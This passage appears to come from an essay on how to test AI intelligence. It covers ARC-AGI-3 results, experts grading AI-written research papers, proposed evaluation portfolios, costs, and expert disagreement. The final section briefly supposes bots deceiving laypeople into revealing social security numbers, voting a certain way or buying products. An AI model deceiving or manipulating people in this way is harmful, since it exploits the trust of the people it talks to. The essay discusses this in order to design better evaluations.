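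AI models now catch up with people on new tests faster than they used to. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every puzzle environment in its new reasoning test, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3% with the standard setup. The test can still separate models under the standard setup, but the wide gap between people and machines that made it interesting lasted less than a year.

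A high score on a fixed test may mean that developers have taught a model the general ability or only how to answer that type of question, and the test can't easily distinguish the two. Experts can, because they can invent new questions and follow up on the answers. This is the best argument for using human examiners, even when the machine isn't pretending to be human.

### Two research papers, graded by the people who knew the answers

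Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give an example of such an examination in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Two groups of researchers had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made them public. Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question of each paper and asked it to write its own. Researchers from each group then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't have memorised the answer or looked it up, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

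The first question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The second was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model for tables no longer resemble its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, further credit for experiments on specialised chips, and full web access.

Both graders rejected the papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing machines, and their initial ideas resembled the human authors' own. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, unconvincing experiments and never started over. In the second project, the agent tried several ways to detect the change in the data, failed, and concluded that none could exist. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, called this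 a "proof by example" fallacy.

This is far more informative than a pass rate. The agents asked AI reviewers for criticism and got much of the same criticism that the human experts later gave, but they mostly responded by adding caveats, which a developer could try to correct. The comparison also shows why experts' predictions are a poor substitute for a test. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a forecast about it expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents got past all but one of their technical obstacles without help.

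The experiment covers two papers with one grader each, which is too few to support a general verdict on AI research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. A rerun of the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model or set of tools. However, developers have released stronger models since.

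It also lacks a human comparison. The original authors had worked for much longer than six days, and the graders had no paper that another researcher had written in the same time. Critics of the GPT-4 experiment complained that interrogators never saw a person and a machine side by side, and the same complaint applies here. A stronger design would also give the question to human researchers, with the same deadline, and hide who wrote each paper. The grades might then be closer, though a human paper would have to be very poor to score below these two.

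### Testing for the AI people want

Some recent proposals would assess what AI is good for as well as what it can do. In 2025, participants at a conference at King's College, Cambridge, where Turing had studied, discussed what should replace his test. Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, in *From Imitation to Insight*, report broad support for a portfolio of tests. Some would measure how efficiently a system learns in an unfamiliar environment or whether it can work out causes by experimenting. Others would record its energy use and its effects on users' well-being and independence.

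The participants also hoped to infer how a machine reaches its answers by studying its pattern of errors and response times. These could reveal whether it had reasoned or only retrieved a familiar answer. They suggested comparing these patterns with normal human ranges, but this risks making the test reward imitation again, because a machine could reason well and still make quite different mistakes from a person.

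In an August 2026 article in Science, Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues proposed evaluating AI from three standpoints, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre. They would ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable or lets their skills decay, and whether its use benefits society as a whole.

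These are sensible things to measure before a school or hospital adopts a system, but they do not replace a test of intelligence. A highly intelligent machine might make its users lazy, and a pocket calculator uses little energy without being intelligent. The proposals imply that whether a machine is as intelligent as a person matters less than people think. That may be right for someone deciding whether to buy a system, but forecasters and governments also need to know what machines can do, whether or not anyone wants them to do it.

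### Cost and disagreement

Long tests by experts take many hours per verdict. Three trials under the rules of the Kurzweil and Kapor bet would take 72 hours of interviews, 54 of them with human witnesses. That is 126 person-hours for nine verdicts on the computer. Jones and Bergen got 1,023 verdicts from their five-minute three-party games, which took at most about 170 person-hours.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than the length of the tests suggests. Assuming everyone is paid $100 an hour, it would cost $35,000 for 25 interrogators to each question one machine and three people. That is a lot for a university laboratory but very little for an AI company. Organisers can also save money by using short games with laypeople to eliminate weak machines before the experts start.

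Finding the experts is harder. Organisers can't rely on people's ratings of their own knowledge, as Hager and colleagues also note, so they would have to test candidates on conversations whose authors they already know. Experts are even scarcer for tests of research ability, because very few people know a new question well enough to grade an answer. Each review takes days, so Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers.

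Experts also disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and about half the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other. The two figures are consistent if each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Committees accepting that share at random would disagree on 37.5% of papers, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

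This matters most for papers near the borderline and less for those that score 1 or 2 out of 6. A single borderline acceptance is weak evidence that an AI can do research, especially if its developer submitted twenty papers and announced only the one that succeeded. Having several graders work separately would help, as would publishing the papers so other experts can check the grades. Kirgis and colleagues released their reviews and most of their records. They also admitted that they disagreed about whether the agents had lacked creativity or had just become stuck on an early idea.

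### Moving the goalposts

For any machine, an expert who looks long enough will find something it can't do. The same is true of any person, so a list of failures proves little on its own. If experts say after every success that the real test is something else, no machine can ever pass. This complaint is common enough that Scientific American titled an article *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

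The article describes an agreement in which a great deal of money may depend on the answer. Under its terms, which Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, Microsoft has first use of OpenAI's technology in its products until OpenAI declares that it has reached artificial general intelligence. A panel of experts must now verify the declaration. If the panel chose its standard only after seeing the system, each company could reasonably suspect the panel of favouring the other.

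The remedy is to settle the questions, the pass mark and the human comparison before the test. Kurzweil and Kapor did much of this in 2002, when neither could know what a chatbot of the 2020s would be like. They could still change the rules by agreement, but only for stated reasons, such as inconsistency or unfairness. Experts can keep their questions secret until the day, as long as they ask people the same ones.

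When a machine passes in a way that the test's designers hadn't foreseen, as Eugene Goostman did with a persona that excused its bad answers, they learn that the test measured the wrong thing. It is then fair to write a better test for next year, as long as they accept that the machine passed this year's.

### What experts can't find out

Even good expert tests can't show how easily a machine deceives non-experts. Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego that many people would like to use bots to get strangers to reveal their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product. A machine that an expert identifies after 90 minutes could still succeed at all of these, because the people it targets aren't experts and may decide within five minutes.

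For this purpose, lay interrogators, short conversations and a single witness are close to the right conditions, though critics see them as flaws. The main unrealistic feature is the warning that the witness may be a machine. Researchers could remove it by having participants chat for some other reason and asking only afterwards whether they had suspected anything, but they would then need to explain the deception to all participants.
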